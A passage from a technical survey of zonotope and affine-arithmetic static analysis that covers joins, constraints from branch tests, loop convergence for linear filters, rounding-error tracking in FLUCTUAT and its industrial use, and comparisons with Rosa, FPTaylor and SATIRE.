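Checking the order takes a lot of computation in general. Goubault and Putot's procedure solves a separate linear program for each combination of signs, so the number of linear programs grows exponentially with the number of noise symbols, reaching about a billion for thirty symbols. In practice an analyzer can usually avoid this. If each perturbation symbol occurs in only one variable, the analyzer can check each variable separately, which takes time proportional to the number of coefficients. If variables share perturbation symbols,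 the separate checks can rule the order out but cannot establish it. For example, 1 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂ are each below 1 + η₁. The pair (1 + ε₁, 1 + ε₂) is below (1 + η₁, 1 + η₂), but it is not below (1 + η₁, 1 + η₁), because the latter implies that the two variables are equal.

### Joining two branches

To join two branches, the analyzer needs an upper bound on the descriptions from both. Two intervals always have a least upper bound, but perturbed affine sets in general have only minimal upper bounds, which are upper bounds with no other upper bound strictly below them. A pair of sets can have several of these, none better than the others in every respect.

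One construction takes the midpoint. It averages the central coefficients and covers half of their difference with new perturbation symbols. The join of 1 + ε₁ and 1 + 2ε₁ is then

1 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.5η₁.

To see that nothing smaller would do, write down the order conditions for X ≤ Z and Y ≤ Z and add them. Every upper bound Z must satisfy

‖P_Z u‖₁ ≥ ½(‖(C_Y − C_X)u‖₁ + ‖P_X u‖₁ + ‖P_Y u‖₁).

If X and Y have the same perturbation zonotope, as when neither has any perturbation symbols yet, the midpoint satisfies this with equality, so it is minimal. Otherwise, the analyzer can first enlarge both perturbation zonotopes to a common one. The midpoint of the enlarged descriptions is still a sound upper bound, but it may not be minimal.

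The midpoint can add one new symbol for each central symbol and one for the constants, at every join. Another join takes less computation. It treats each variable separately and keeps only the dependence on noise symbols that the two forms share. Its constant is the middle of the smallest interval that contains both ranges. For each noise symbol, it uses the coefficient closer to zero if the signs agree, and 0 if they don't. It then adds one new symbol, with the coefficient that makes the result's range equal to that interval. For example, 3 + ε₁ + 2ε₂ and 1 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ have ranges [0, 6] and [−2, 4], so the joined range is [−2, 6]. The coefficients of ε₁ have opposite signs, and the smaller coefficient of ε₂ is 1, so the join is 2 + ε₂ + 3η₁.

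Goubault and Putot compare the constructions on the two descriptions

x = 1 + 2ε₁, y = −1 + ε₁ − 2ε₂
x = 3 + ε₁, y = 1 + 2ε₁ − ε₂.

| Description | Range of x | Range of y | Range of y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches, exactly | [−1, 4] | [−4, 4] | [−5, 1] |
| Midpoint join | [−1, 5] | [−5, 5] | [−5, 1] |
| Cheaper join | [−1, 4] | [−4, 4] | [−6, 3] |
| Another minimal upper bound | [−1, 4] | [−4, 4] | [−5, 2] |

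The midpoint is exact for y − x but too wide for x and y. The join that needs less computation is always exact for x and y separately, by construction, but gives a wider range for their difference. The last row is x = 1.5 + ε₁ + 0.5η₁ + η₂ and y = ε₁ − ε₂ + η₁ + η₃. It and the midpoint are both minimal upper bounds, and neither is below the other, so these two branches have no least upper bound. The analyzer therefore cannot guarantee the best result, but every row in the table is still sound.

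The cheaper join gives each variable its own perturbation symbol, so it can also lose relations that hold in both branches. Putot's example starts with x₁ and x₂ in [1, 3]. One branch adds 2 to both variables, the other leaves them alone, and the program then computes x₂ − x₁. Joining the variables separately gives

x₁ = 3 + ε₁ + η₁
x₂ = 3 + ε₂ + η₂,

so the difference lies in [−4, 4]. But x₂ − x₁ = ε₂ − ε₁ holds in both branches. An improved join first finds all such common linear relations, by solving a system of linear equations. It then joins only as many variables as it must and reconstructs the others from the relations. Here it joins x₁ as before and derives x₂ = 3 + ε₂ + η₁. The difference is ε₂ − ε₁ again, with the exact range [−2, 2].

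Even so, joins discard information about which branch ran. In the function f, η₁ takes only the values −1 and 1, but the analysis allows every value in between. Goubault and Putot suggest tying such symbols to the branch condition, but leave this to later work.

### Tests as constraints on noise symbols

A branch condition also restricts which values reach the branch. A zonotope usually cannot express this condition, so in 2010 Ghorbal and colleagues proposed keeping the affine forms unchanged and recording the condition as a constraint on the noise symbols.

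In an example from Putot, x lies in [0, 1] and y = 2x, so x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y = 1 + ε₁. The program tests y ≥ 1 and then computes z = y − x. Narrowing only the interval of y leaves x unchanged and puts z in [0, 1]. Recording the test as ε₁ ≥ 0 also narrows x, because x contains the same symbol. Then z = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ lies in [0.5, 1], which is exact. The analyzer never has to run earlier operations backwards to find what a test implies for other variables.

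For an equality test the analyzer can also change the forms. Suppose that the program tests whether x₁ = 4 + ε₁ + ε₂ + η₁ equals x₂ = −ε₁ + 3ε₂. Their ranges are [1, 7] and [−4, 4], so intervals put the common value in [1, 4]. The test means that

4 + 2ε₁ − 2ε₂ + η₁ = 0,

which forces ε₁ into [−1, −0.5], ε₂ into [0.5, 1] and η₁ into [−1, 0]. Any weighted average of the two forms now represents the common value. Ghorbal and colleagues choose the one with the narrowest range under the new constraints, which here is the plain average 2 + 2ε₂ + 0.5η₁. Its range is [2.5, 4], and these are exactly the values that x₁ and x₂ can share.

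Their main example is harder. For x in [0, 10], the program sets y = x² − x. If y ≥ 0 it replaces y with x/10, and otherwise with x² + 2. The second branch runs only for x between 0 and 1, so the final y lies in [0, 3]. Intervals, octagons, polyhedra and plain zonotopes all give a range at least as large as [0, 102], because none of them derives a bound on x from the bound on y. With constraints, the second branch requires

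32.5 + 45ε₁ + 12.5ε₂ ≤ 0,

where ε₂ comes from the square. Since ε₂ is at least −1, ε₁ is at most −0.444 and x at most 2.78. The analyzer then squares x again. If it linearized the square around ε₁ = 0 as usual, it would get a range of about [−18, 30] for x² + 2. Linearizing around the middle of the narrower range gives [0.07, 9.73] instead. After the join, y lies in [0, 9.73]. This is still three times the exact width, mostly because the constraint came from a linear approximation of x² − x.

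The 2010 implementation used only interval constraints to handle tests, which keeps the complexity of every operation linear or at worst quadratic in the number of symbols. Some neural-network verifiers later put linear constraints on noise symbols to handle ReLU neurons.

The implementation extends the APRON domain that Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot had described in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*. Ghorbal and colleagues compared it on five small programs with APRON's other domains and with FLUCTUAT, which at that time combined affine forms with ordinary intervals:

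| Analysis | InterQ1 | Cosine | InterL2 | InterQ2 | ItvPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [0, 1875] | [−1, 1] | 0.1 | 0.36 | ≥ 3 |
| Octagons | [−3750, 6093] | [−1.50, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | ≥ −2.21 |
| Polyhedra | [−2578, 4687] | [−1.50, 1] | [0.1, 0.4] | [−0.8, 1] | ≥ −2 |
| Plain Taylor1+ | [−2·10⁶, 5·10⁶] | [−4.43, 4.71] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | no bound |
| FLUCTUAT | [0, 2500] | [−1.073, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | ≥ −2 |
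| Constrained Taylor1+ | [−312, 1875] | [−1, 1] | [0.1, 1] | [−0.8, 1] | ≥ −2 |

InterQ1 combines linear tests with quadratic expressions, and Cosine approximates the cosine by cubic pieces. InterL2 and InterQ2 compute a piecewise function and then narrow the input to the values where it equals 1. Without constraints, Taylor1+ is the worst or tied for the worst on every program, so its good bounds on products help little in code with many tests. With constraints, it is exact on Cosine and finds the exact upper end on InterQ1, where FLUCTUAT has the better lower end. Polyhedra are clearly better on InterL2 and equally good on the other two programs. Ghorbal and colleagues conclude that combining the affine forms with constraints works better than combining them with separate intervals. The table mostly supports this, but they chose the five programs themselves.

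Putot also reports an experiment with g(g(x)) for x in [−2, 2], where

g(x) = √(x² − x + 0.5) / √(x² + 0.5).

A chain of tests splits the input range into pieces, up to 500 in the timing runs. The constrained domain scaled well and gave narrower results than boxes, octagons and polyhedra. Adding a piece sometimes widened the result, as it did when going from two pieces to three and from four to five. Putot explains that the linear approximation is worse when g(g(x)) changes direction near the middle of a piece than at an edge.

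### Loops and linear filters

As with intervals, the analyzer bounds a loop by repeated estimates, each time joining the result of the loop body with the previous description. In a lattice with the right properties, such a sequence has a least limit. Perturbed affine sets don't form a lattice, but Goubault and Putot prove that if the number of noise symbols is fixed and the descriptions stay bounded as they grow, they converge to a minimal upper bound, though not necessarily a least one. The number of symbols has to be fixed because zonotopes with more and more sides can approach a disk, which is not a zonotope. To keep the descriptions bounded, the analyzer sets a very large interval in advance and reports no bound if a variable leaves it.

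Checking whether the analyzer can stop takes little computation. Each new description X′ is above the old one, X, by construction. If the perturbation zonotope has not grown, the right-hand side of the order condition is at most 0, so C_X′ and C_X must be equal and nothing has changed. The analyzer first compares the variables one by one and runs the full comparison only if that test passes.

The main convergence result concerns linear recursive filters, which compute each output from recent inputs and from their own earlier outputs. They are very common in control software. Putot's running example is

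xᵢ = 0.7eᵢ − 1.3eᵢ₋₁ + 1.1eᵢ₋₂ + 1.4xᵢ₋₁ − 0.7xᵢ₋₂,

with x₀ = x₁ = 0 and every input eᵢ in [0, 1]. The filter is stable, meaning that bounded inputs give bounded outputs, because the roots of z² − 1.4z + 0.7 have modulus 0.84, which is below 1. If every input is 0.5, the output settles at 0.833. Interval arithmetic cannot find a bound, because the width of the new output includes 1.4 times the width of the last one and 0.7 times the width of the one before.

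Affine forms compute each pass exactly, but joining after every pass introduces errors faster than the filter damps them. Running q passes between joins can fix this. Ignoring the inputs, one pass multiplies the last two outputs by the matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (−0.7, 1.4), so q passes multiply them by A^q. Errors from a join must shrink before the next one if the absolute values in each row of A^q add up to less than 1. For A the sums are 1 and 2.1. A⁵ has rows (−0.549, 0.216) and (−0.151, −0.247), with sums of 0.76 and 0.40, so joining every fifth pass is enough.

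This works for stable linear filters of any order, because the powers of the filter's matrix tend to zero. Goubault and Putot prove in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008) that some q always leads to finite bounds. These bounds may not be tight, but a larger q improves them. In the example, q = 5 gives [−1.63, 3.30] and q = 16 gives [−1.30, 2.8244]. The second result is almost exact, since x₂, the first computed output, can be as low as −1.3 and x₈ can be as high as 2.824.

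In real arithmetic, the iteration would approach its limit forever. With floating-point coefficients and q = 16, it stops after 18 rounds. Keeping only the coefficients that are identical in both forms at each join reduces this to 4 rounds. FLUCTUAT also deliberately lowers the precision of its own numbers from round to round, and accounts for the loss in the bounds, so that the bounds stop changing sooner.

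The required q grows as a filter gets closer to instability. In their slides, Goubault and Putot estimate it as log 2 / (−log |λ|), where |λ| is the largest modulus of a root. This is about 4 for the example, around 15 for a modulus of 0.95 and 138 for 0.995. Each pass adds a new input with its own noise symbol, so filters close to instability need many symbols, though Goubault and Putot consider tens of thousands manageable.

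Putot compared Taylor1+ with APRON's other domains on these filters. Boxes and octagons diverged even with the loop fully unrolled. Polyhedra gave the exact bounds for the second-order filter in about the same time as Taylor1+. Putot stopped the polyhedra analysis of an order-8 filter after 24 hours, while Taylor1+ took 2 to 10 times as long as it had on the second-order filter. Linear filters suit zonotopes particularly well because every operation between joins is exact. Putot describes the convergence results as partial because they cover a restricted class of programs and rely on an older version of the join.

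### Reusable function summaries

A program may call the same function in many places. The form y = ε₁ + η₁ describes the output of f as its input plus a value in [−1, 1], so the analyzer can reuse it for any call with an input in [−1, 1] without analyzing f again.

For functions in general, Putot stores a summary that consists of two descriptions, one of the arguments and one of the result, with shared noise symbols. Let mult(a, b) return a · (b − 2). The program calls mult(x + 1, x) and then mult(x, 2x), with x = ε₁ in [−1, 1]. After the first call, the summary is

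a = 1 + ε₁, b = ε₁, result = −1.5 − ε₁ + 0.5η₁.

The second call has the arguments ε₁ and 2ε₁, which are not below those in the summary, so the analyzer joins the two sets of arguments and analyzes the function once more:

a = 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5η₂
b = 1.5ε₁ + 0.5η₃
result = −0.25 − 1.25ε₁ − η₂ + 0.25η₃ + 2.25η₄.

By itself, this result has the range [−5, 4.5]. But η₂ and η₃ represent how the arguments vary from call to call, so the analyzer can solve for them in a particular call. For the second call, ε₁ = 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5η₂ gives η₂ = −1, and 2ε₁ = 1.5ε₁ + 0.5η₃ gives η₃ = ε₁. Substituting both gives 0.75 − ε₁ + 2.25η₄, with range [−2.5, 4]. Analyzing the call directly gives [−2, 4], which is only slightly narrower.

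The summary is less precise for the first call, where η₂ = 1 and η₃ = −ε₁. It gives the range [−5, 2.5], while the direct analysis gives [−3, 0]. The coefficient 2.25 of η₄ covers the nonlinear part of the product for all arguments in the summary, and substitution can't reduce it. A summary saves time but loses precision on nonlinear functions whose arguments differ a lot between calls.

### Sensitivity and worst-case inputs

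The survey lecture *Static analysis by abstract interpretation of numerical programs and systems, and FLUCTUAT* gives test generation as another use of functional abstraction, besides modular verification. As in the square-root example, the coefficients of the input symbols can point to the worst input. For the hundredth output of the filter, Putot finds

x₉₉ = 0.83 + 7.8 · 10⁻⁹ε₁ − 2.1 · 10⁻⁸ε₂ − … − 0.16ε₉₉ + 0.35ε₁₀₀,

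where εᵢ₊₁ belongs to the input eᵢ. The earliest inputs have almost no influence by then. Since the filter is linear, the form is exact, and so is its range, [−1.0907, 2.7574]. It also gives the inputs that produce the largest output: set eᵢ to 1 if its coefficient is positive and to 0 if it is negative.

If the program is not linear, the form also contains perturbation symbols, and the signs of the central coefficients only suggest a bad input. To get certainty for at least some of the inputs, Putot uses affine forms whose coefficients are intervals that bound the derivative of the result with respect to each noise symbol. Take x² − x with x = 2.5 + 0.5ε₁, so x lies in [2, 3]. At ε₁ = 0 the value is 3.75, and the derivative with respect to ε₁ is always between 1.5 and 2.5. The form is therefore

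3.75 + [1.5, 2.5]ε₁.

As ε₁ rises from 0 to 1, the value rises by at least 1.5, and as ε₁ falls from 0 to −1, the value falls by at least 1.5. The program is therefore certain to reach every value in [2.25, 5.25], which makes this interval an under-approximation. The same form also gives the usual outer bound, [1.25, 6.25]. The exact range, [2, 6], lies between the two.

Putot tested this on the filter with a small nonlinear term, 0.005eᵢeᵢ₋₁, added to each output. The outer bound for x₉₉ is [−1.1018, 2.7768]. The interval coefficients of the last seven inputs do not contain 0, so the direction of their effect is certain. To make x₉₉ as large as possible, e₉₈ must be 0 and the other six must be 1. The coefficient of e₉₂ is [−0.0577, 0.0635], which contains 0, so the direction of its effect is uncertain. Putot chose values for e₉₂ and the 92 inputs before it from the signs of the central coefficients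 in the ordinary form. Running the filter on these inputs gave an output of 2.7664, so the true maximum lies between 2.7664 and 2.7768. A simulation with a billion random input sequences took an hour and found no output above 2.2114.

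## Separating the rounding error from the ideal value

The affine form for the filter's hundredth output gives its exact range in real arithmetic. A machine rounds nine times per pass, once for each multiplication and addition, but the form includes none of these errors.

Affine arithmetic cannot be applied directly to machine values, because it relies on algebraic laws that do not hold in floating-point arithmetic. In affine arithmetic, (a + b) − b has the same form as a, since the coefficients of b cancel. In single precision, with a = 1 and b = 10¹¹, the machine returns 0. Putot gives a C program that sets x to 10¹¹ − 1 and y to 10¹¹ + 1 and computes 1/(x − y). Single-precision numbers of this size are 8,192 apart, so x and y are rounded to the same number and the program divides by zero. An analyzer that treated affine forms as machine values would compute x − y = −2 and miss the division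 by zero.

One remedy is to widen each result by its possible rounding error. The widened range covers all machine values, which is enough to rule out an overflow, but it doesn't bound their distance from the real values. Goubault and Putot tried this with polyhedra on y = (x − 1)⁴ in single precision, for x in [0, 1]. The analysis put the real value in [0, 1] and the machine value in about [−6 · 10⁻⁷, 1 + 6 · 10⁻⁷]. It didn't relate the two values to each other, so the intervals don't exclude a machine result of 0 where the real value is 1. An analysis that tracks the error itself bounds it by 4.2 · 10⁻⁷.

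### The triplet and its transformers

In that analysis, which Goubault and Putot published in 2011, each variable has a machine value f, a real value r and an error e = r − f. (Some of their other papers use the opposite sign.) The analyzer stores an interval for f and affine forms for r and e:

r = r₀ + Σᵢ rᵢεᵢ
e = e₀ + Σᵢ mᵢεᵢ + Σₗ eₗμₗ.

The value symbols εᵢ stand for uncertainty in the real values, for example in the inputs. Each error symbol μₗ stands for the rounding at line l of the program. The error form contains both kinds of symbol because an error can depend on the input. For instance, if a program multiplies x by an inexact constant, the resulting error is proportional to x. The triplet compares the two executions operation by operation, so it assumes that both take the same branch at every test.

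Suppose the exact result of an operation lies in [a, b]. By the standard bound, rounding changes it by at most

u = max(δr · max(|fl(a)|, |fl(b)|), δa).

The new error therefore lies in [−u, u]. It also lies in [a, b] − [fl(a), fl(b)], which is narrower when a and b are nearly equal, so the analyzer intersects the two intervals. For the single-precision constant 0.1, the intersection is the exact error, −1.49 · 10⁻⁹. The analyzer writes the intersection as [c − d, c + d] and adds c + dμₗ to the error form, where μₗ is a new symbol.

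For z = x + y, the analyzer adds the real values, r_z = r_x + r_y, and the operands' existing errors, e_x + e_y. The machine adds f_x and f_y, whose exact sum is r_z − e_x − e_y. The analyzer computes the range of this affine form, derives the new rounding error from that range, and adds this error to e_x + e_y to get e_z. It then bounds f_z by the intersection of two intervals, one from adding the machine intervals and one from the range of r_z − e_z.

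In a multiplication, the machine multiplies r_x − e_x by r_y − e_y. The errors of the operands therefore contribute

r_x r_y − (r_x − e_x)(r_y − e_y) = r_y e_x + r_x e_y − e_x e_y.

The analyzer evaluates the right-hand side by the usual rules for affine products and adds the new rounding error as before.

Goubault and Putot multiply a single-precision x in [0, 1] by 0.1. Here r_x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and e_x = 0, so r_z = 0.05 + 0.05ε₁. The error in 0.1 contributes (0.5 + 0.5ε₁) · (−1.49 · 10⁻⁹), and the product itself rounds on line 3, which gives

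e_z = −7.45 · 10⁻¹⁰(1 + ε₁) + 3.72 · 10⁻⁹μ₃.

The last coefficient is half the gap between neighboring single-precision numbers near 0.1. FLUCTUAT's bound here is slightly tighter than the 5.96 · 10⁻⁹ that the formula for u would give.

Correlations between the real values can also reduce the error. Let x be a double-precision number in [0, 2], and let the program compute y = 0.75x and z = x − y. Intervals put y in [0, 1.5] and z in [−1.5, 2], with an error of up to 1.11 · 10⁻¹⁶ from the product and another 2.22 · 10⁻¹⁶ from the subtraction. The affine forms are

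r_x = 1 + ε₁
r_y = 0.75 + 0.75ε₁, e_y = 1.11 · 10⁻¹⁶μ₂
r_z = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁.

This gives the exact range [0, 0.5] for the real value of z. The subtraction adds no error. By Sterbenz's theorem, the difference x − y of two floating-point numbers is itself a floating-point number if y/2 ≤ x ≤ 2y, and here y is about three quarters of x. So e_z is −1.11 · 10⁻¹⁶μ₂, a third of the interval bound. The intervals alone are not enough to establish the theorem's condition, because they allow x = 0 together with y = 1.5.

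### The analyzer's own rounding

FLUCTUAT also computes in finite precision, with floating-point numbers whose length the user can set. It keeps the noise terms for its own rounding separate from the others, so the user can see how much of a bound comes from the analyzer's limited precision.

The recurrence from the first section, which Jean-Michel Muller proposed and William Kahan analyzed, has a real limit of 6, but computing it in any finite precision eventually gives 100. After 10 passes, FLUCTUAT bounds the real value between 5.8812 and 5.8815 and puts the error near −94.126, so the machine value is already about 100. After 100 passes, it finds no finite bound on the real value or the error with its default precision of 60 bits, or even with 400. With 500 bits, the interval version finds a machine value of 100, a real value of 5.999… and an error of −94.000… in less than 0.15 seconds.

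The general solution explains these numbers. Every solution has the form xₙ = vₙ₊₁/vₙ with

vₙ = α · 100ⁿ + β · 6ⁿ + γ · 5ⁿ.

The exact starting values make α zero, so the ratio tends to 6. Rounding the starting value 61/11 makes α slightly different from zero. The α term then grows by a factor of 100/6 per pass relative to the 6ⁿ term, so each pass loses about 4.06 bits of accuracy. A hundred passes lose about 406 bits, so 400 bits of precision are too few and 500 are enough. No precision is enough for an unlimited number of passes, and FLUCTUAT reports no bound in that case.

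In *Static Analysis of the Accuracy in Control Systems*, Goubault, Putot and colleagues use a loop that multiplies x by 0.1 to illustrate why FLUCTUAT lowers its precision in stable loops. Each pass changes the error bound ω, measured in units of one rounding, to 1 + 0.1ω. In exact arithmetic, the bound would keep growing toward 1.111… without reaching it. With three digits and upward rounding, the bounds are 1, 1.1, 1.11 and 1.12, after which 1.12 repeats and the analyzer has a fixpoint.

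### Tracing errors to program lines

Because each error symbol belongs to a line, the final error form divides the bound among the lines of the program. The first section added 0.5 to 0.1 in single precision. Suppose the program then multiplies the sum by 0.1 again:

line 1: x = 0.1
line 2: y = 0.5
line 3: z = x + y
line 4: t = x · z

The machine's t exceeds 0.06 by about 2.4 · 10⁻⁹. Line 1 contributes 1.04 · 10⁻⁹ of this, line 3 contributes 2.23 · 10⁻⁹ and line 4 contributes −8.9 · 10⁻¹⁰. Line 1's share is 1.49 · 10⁻⁹ · (0.6 + 0.1), because the error in x reaches t both directly and through z. A product of two errors has no single origin, so the interval version of the domain collects such products in a separate term, which is only 3.6 · 10⁻¹⁷ here. The affine version merges them with the rest of the error, because Goubault and Putot found that a separate term converged much more slowly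 in loops.

FLUCTUAT displays these shares of the error as a graph next to the source code. For a conjugate gradient solver on a 4 × 4 system, it attributed up to 9.2 · 10⁻⁶ of the error in one component to the matrix-vector product, 6.6 · 10⁻⁶ to the dot product and 5.5 · 10⁻⁶ to the routine that combines vectors. The uncertainty in the matrix contributed only 2.6 · 10⁻¹¹.

Joins lose some of the information about which line introduced each error. Suppose y has the error 2.22 · 10⁻¹⁶μ₂, and one branch sets z = 2y + 1 while the other sets z = y + 2. The joined error is 2.22 · 10⁻¹⁶μ₂ + 1.11 · 10⁻¹⁵μ₄. The first term keeps the dependence on line 2 that both branches share, and the second assigns the rest of the error to line 4, where the branches meet. Converting a number to an integer also reassigns all its earlier errors to the line of the conversion.

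### A square root and a filter

Goubault and Putot analyzed a program that computes √I by a method named after Alston Householder. It starts from x = 1/I and repeats

x := x(1.875 + Ix²(−1.25 + 0.375Ix²)),

which converges to 1/√I. The loop stops when the relative change between two iterates is at most 10⁻⁸, and the program returns 1/x. In real arithmetic it converges quickly. In single precision it never stops for some inputs, such as I = 16.000005. Two different single-precision numbers just below 1/4 differ by at least 6 · 10⁻⁸ in relative terms, so the loop can stop only if two successive iterates are identical.

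For I in [16, 16.1], FLUCTUAT bounds the final relative change by 3.67 · 10⁻⁹ in real arithmetic but only by 2.79 · 10⁻⁷ in single precision. It therefore warns that the machine may keep iterating after the ideal program has stopped, and it finds no limit on the number of iterations. For the double-precision version, FLUCTUAT proves in three seconds that the loop always runs six times. The result is within 1.03 · 10⁻⁸ of the true square root in real arithmetic, and rounding adds at most 1.05 · 10⁻¹⁴. The interval version bounds neither the values nor the number of iterations.

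The next example is a family of second-order filters like the one in the previous section, but with uncertain coefficients. The factor 1.4, for instance, can now be any number in [1.39, 1.41]. For any number of passes, the output lies in [−15.1, 16.6], with an error of at most 7.9 · 10⁻¹⁴. Unrolling the first 200 passes narrows the range to [−5.63, 7.13] and the error bound to 2.93 · 10⁻¹⁴.

As with values, the signs of the coefficients mᵢ suggest which inputs make the error large, although nobody can choose the values of the error symbols. Goubault and Putot found inputs with errors of −2.49 · 10⁻¹⁴ and 2.6 · 10⁻¹⁴, so the bound of 2.93 · 10⁻¹⁴ is at most about 13% too high. In *Towards an industrial use of FLUCTUAT on safety-critical avionics software*, Delmas, Goubault and colleagues had already reduced the bound to 2.61 · 10⁻¹⁴ by splitting the ranges of two coefficients into ten pieces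 each. That is almost equal to the largest error found, but the analysis took 49 minutes instead of 21 seconds.

### Industrial use

Goubault and Putot report these times for industrial programs on a laptop:

| Program | Lines of C | Loop analysis | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a navigation code | about 10,000 | fixpoint | 33 s | 20 MB |
| Monitoring of a physical process | about 800 | fixpoint | 188 s | 94 MB |
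| Part of a navigation code | about 1,000 | 20,000 passes unrolled | 520 s | 16 MB |

The 800-line program took almost six times as long to analyze as the 10,000-line one, so analysis time depends more on a program's numerical content than on its length. Delmas and colleagues mention a 33,000-line program for Astrium's Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo spacecraft, and in 2013 Putot reported that the largest code analyzed had about 50,000 lines.

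Airbus uses libraries of small numerical functions in its flight-control software and wanted a bound on the rounding error of each function. Delmas and colleagues show the procedure on similar functions because the real code is confidential. For an approximation of the arctangent, FLUCTUAT took 10 milliseconds to bound the rounding error by 4.83 · 10⁻¹⁶ for all finite double-precision inputs.

The sine function, which interpolates between the entries of a table with one value per half degree, took more work. The analysis first exposed a bug in which a rounded division made the program read past the end of the table, for example for angles just below 540 degrees. After Delmas and colleagues corrected this, they split [−180, 180] into 720 equal pieces. The analysis then took four hours and gave an error bound of 0.0175. This is twice the largest step between table entries, as one would expect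 if the analyzer could not determine which entry the program reads at the boundary between two pieces. They then treated each table point as a separate case, which reduced the bound to 4.97 · 10⁻¹⁶ and the time to 97 seconds.

FLUCTUAT attributed over 99% of this last bound to the line dx = 2 · x. Doubling a binary floating-point number is exact unless it overflows, but the transformer for products adds a rounding error there because it uses only the range of the result. The breakdown by line therefore shows where a bound comes from, which may not be where the machine loses accuracy. Symbolic execution, which follows single runs from sample inputs, estimated the error at only 1.05 · 10⁻¹⁶.

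A library function at the engine manufacturer Hispano-Suiza computed square roots with Householder's method. Goubault and colleagues split the input range [0.1, 20] into 100,000 pieces and proved that the function needs one to six iterations there, with a rounding error of at most 2.56 · 10⁻¹³. But the function was meant for inputs from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁵⁰, and symbolic execution showed that it could need 95 iterations over that range, too many for a real-time controller. Hispano-Suiza has since changed the algorithm. For a complete engine-control program of 2,358 lines, Goubault and colleagues had results only for individual test scenarios. In one scenario, with 2,500 successive inputs, the error in the fuel flow stayed below 10⁻³.

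They also analyzed a filter representative of the software that shuts down French nuclear reactors. In a worst-case scenario, its output lies in [3.9, 26.9], with a single-precision rounding error of at most 1.91 · 10⁻⁴. Limiting how fast the input can change narrowed the output range to [8.33, 22.5] but did not change the error bound.

For the Airbus functions, Putot compares FLUCTUAT's bounds with those that engineers had derived by hand. FLUCTUAT's bounds were usually of the same magnitude and sometimes up to ten times tighter, and the analysis was faster and easier than deriving them by hand. All of these reports come from FLUCTUAT's developers and their industrial partners, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on the confidential code.

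### Rosa, Daisy and Gappa

Tao and colleagues classify FLUCTUAT, Gappa, Rosa and Daisy as tools that compute error bounds by abstract interpretation, but the tools accept different programs. FLUCTUAT analyzes C programs with loops, arrays and pointers. According to *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub* (2025), Daisy takes non-recursive functions in Scala, while Gappa has its own input language and supports eleven rounding modes, but only for arithmetic operations. Rosa takes a program written in real arithmetic, along with the accuracy it must have, and compiles it into finite-precision code. According to *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015), Rosa uses affine forms and tightens their bounds with an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of constraints has a solution.

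*Towards a Compiler for Reals* (2014) compares Rosa with FLUCTUAT on three loops:

| Loop | Passes | Rosa's error bound | FLUCTUAT's error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50 | 2.21 · 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.43 · 10⁻¹³ |
| Pendulum | 100 | 8.82 · 10⁻¹⁴ | none |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 3.89 · 10⁻⁵ | none |
| Running mean | 100 | 3.21 · 10⁻⁷ | 9.92 · 10⁻⁹ |
| Running mean | 4,000 | 5.12 · 10⁻⁶ | 1.06 · 10⁻⁸ |
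| Jupiter and the Sun | 50 | 1.30 · 10⁻¹¹ | none |

Rosa does not unroll the loop. It computes how much one pass can amplify an existing error, K, and how much new error it can add, σ. If the initial error is λ, the error after k passes is at most

Kᵏλ + (1 + K + … + Kᵏ⁻¹)σ,

where K is a matrix if the loop has several variables. The analysis time therefore hardly depends on k. FLUCTUAT found no fixpoint for these loops, so the experimenters unrolled them. On the running mean, which is simple enough for affine forms to track accurately, this gave a bound almost 500 times tighter after 4,000 passes, but took about 150 times as long. On the two strongly nonlinear loops, the affine errors soon grew without bound. The comparison favors Rosa somewhat, because its users must specify the ranges of the loop variables, while FLUCTUAT has to derive them.

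### Taylor expansion with optimization

FPTaylor keeps the error as a formula in the inputs and maximizes it only at the end. Let a program compute intermediate results s₁, …, sₙ, the last of which is the output F. If operation j rounds with a relative error δⱼ of at most u in size, the first-order error of the output is

Σⱼ (∂F/∂sⱼ) · sⱼ · δⱼ.

The derivative says how strongly the output responds to a change in sⱼ. A global optimizer then bounds the error by

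u · max over all inputs x of Σⱼ |(∂F/∂sⱼ) · sⱼ|.

Symbolic formulas give tighter bounds than affine error terms when operations have their largest rounding errors at different inputs. Take F = x(1 − x) for x in [0, 1], computed as s₁ = 1 − x and s₂ = x · s₁. Both terms of the symbolic error sum equal x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4, so the bound is 0.5u. With the triplet, 1 − x is at most 1 and contributes an error uμ₁. Multiplying this error by x, which is also at most 1, leaves up to u. The final product is at most 1/4 and adds 0.25u, for a total of 1.25u. The affine bound is larger because it combines the largest rounding error of 1 − x, at x = 0, with the largest amplification of that error, at x = 1. Splitting the input range in half reduces the affine bound to about 0.81u, and finer splitting brings it closer to 0.5u. Symbolic formulas thus have the greatest advantage on short nonlinear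 expressions with wide input ranges.

Long programs make the formulas hard to handle. *Numerical Fuzz* (2024) describes examples with more than 50 operations as intractable for most tools, including FPTaylor and Gappa. *Satire* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) puts FPTaylor's limit at about 200 operations, because FPTaylor sums the error over paths whose number can grow exponentially. The paper's tool, also called SATIRE, accumulates the derivatives in one backward pass through the computation. In 14 minutes, it bounded the error of multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices, which takes about four million operations, by 1.86 · 10⁻¹².

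SATIRE can also replace large subexpressions with new variables, each with a range and an error. On a 4,096-point Fourier transform, this reduced the analysis time from 47 minutes to 74 seconds and raised the bound only from 1.82 · 10⁻¹² to 2.02 · 10⁻¹². But the new variables lose their correlations, and on one conjugate gradient problem the bound became about 40 times larger.

SATIRE ignores products of two rounding errors, which FLUCTUAT covers with the term e_x e_y. Tirpankar and colleagues justify this by saying that these products are of the order of the subnormal numbers, below 1.2 · 10⁻³⁸ in single precision. But the square of the unit roundoff is much larger, 3.6 · 10⁻¹⁵, and large second derivatives can amplify it. The bounds held in tests with a million random inputs per program, and *Numerical Fuzz* calls the tool "empirically sound", but such tests are weaker than a proof that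 the bounds always hold.

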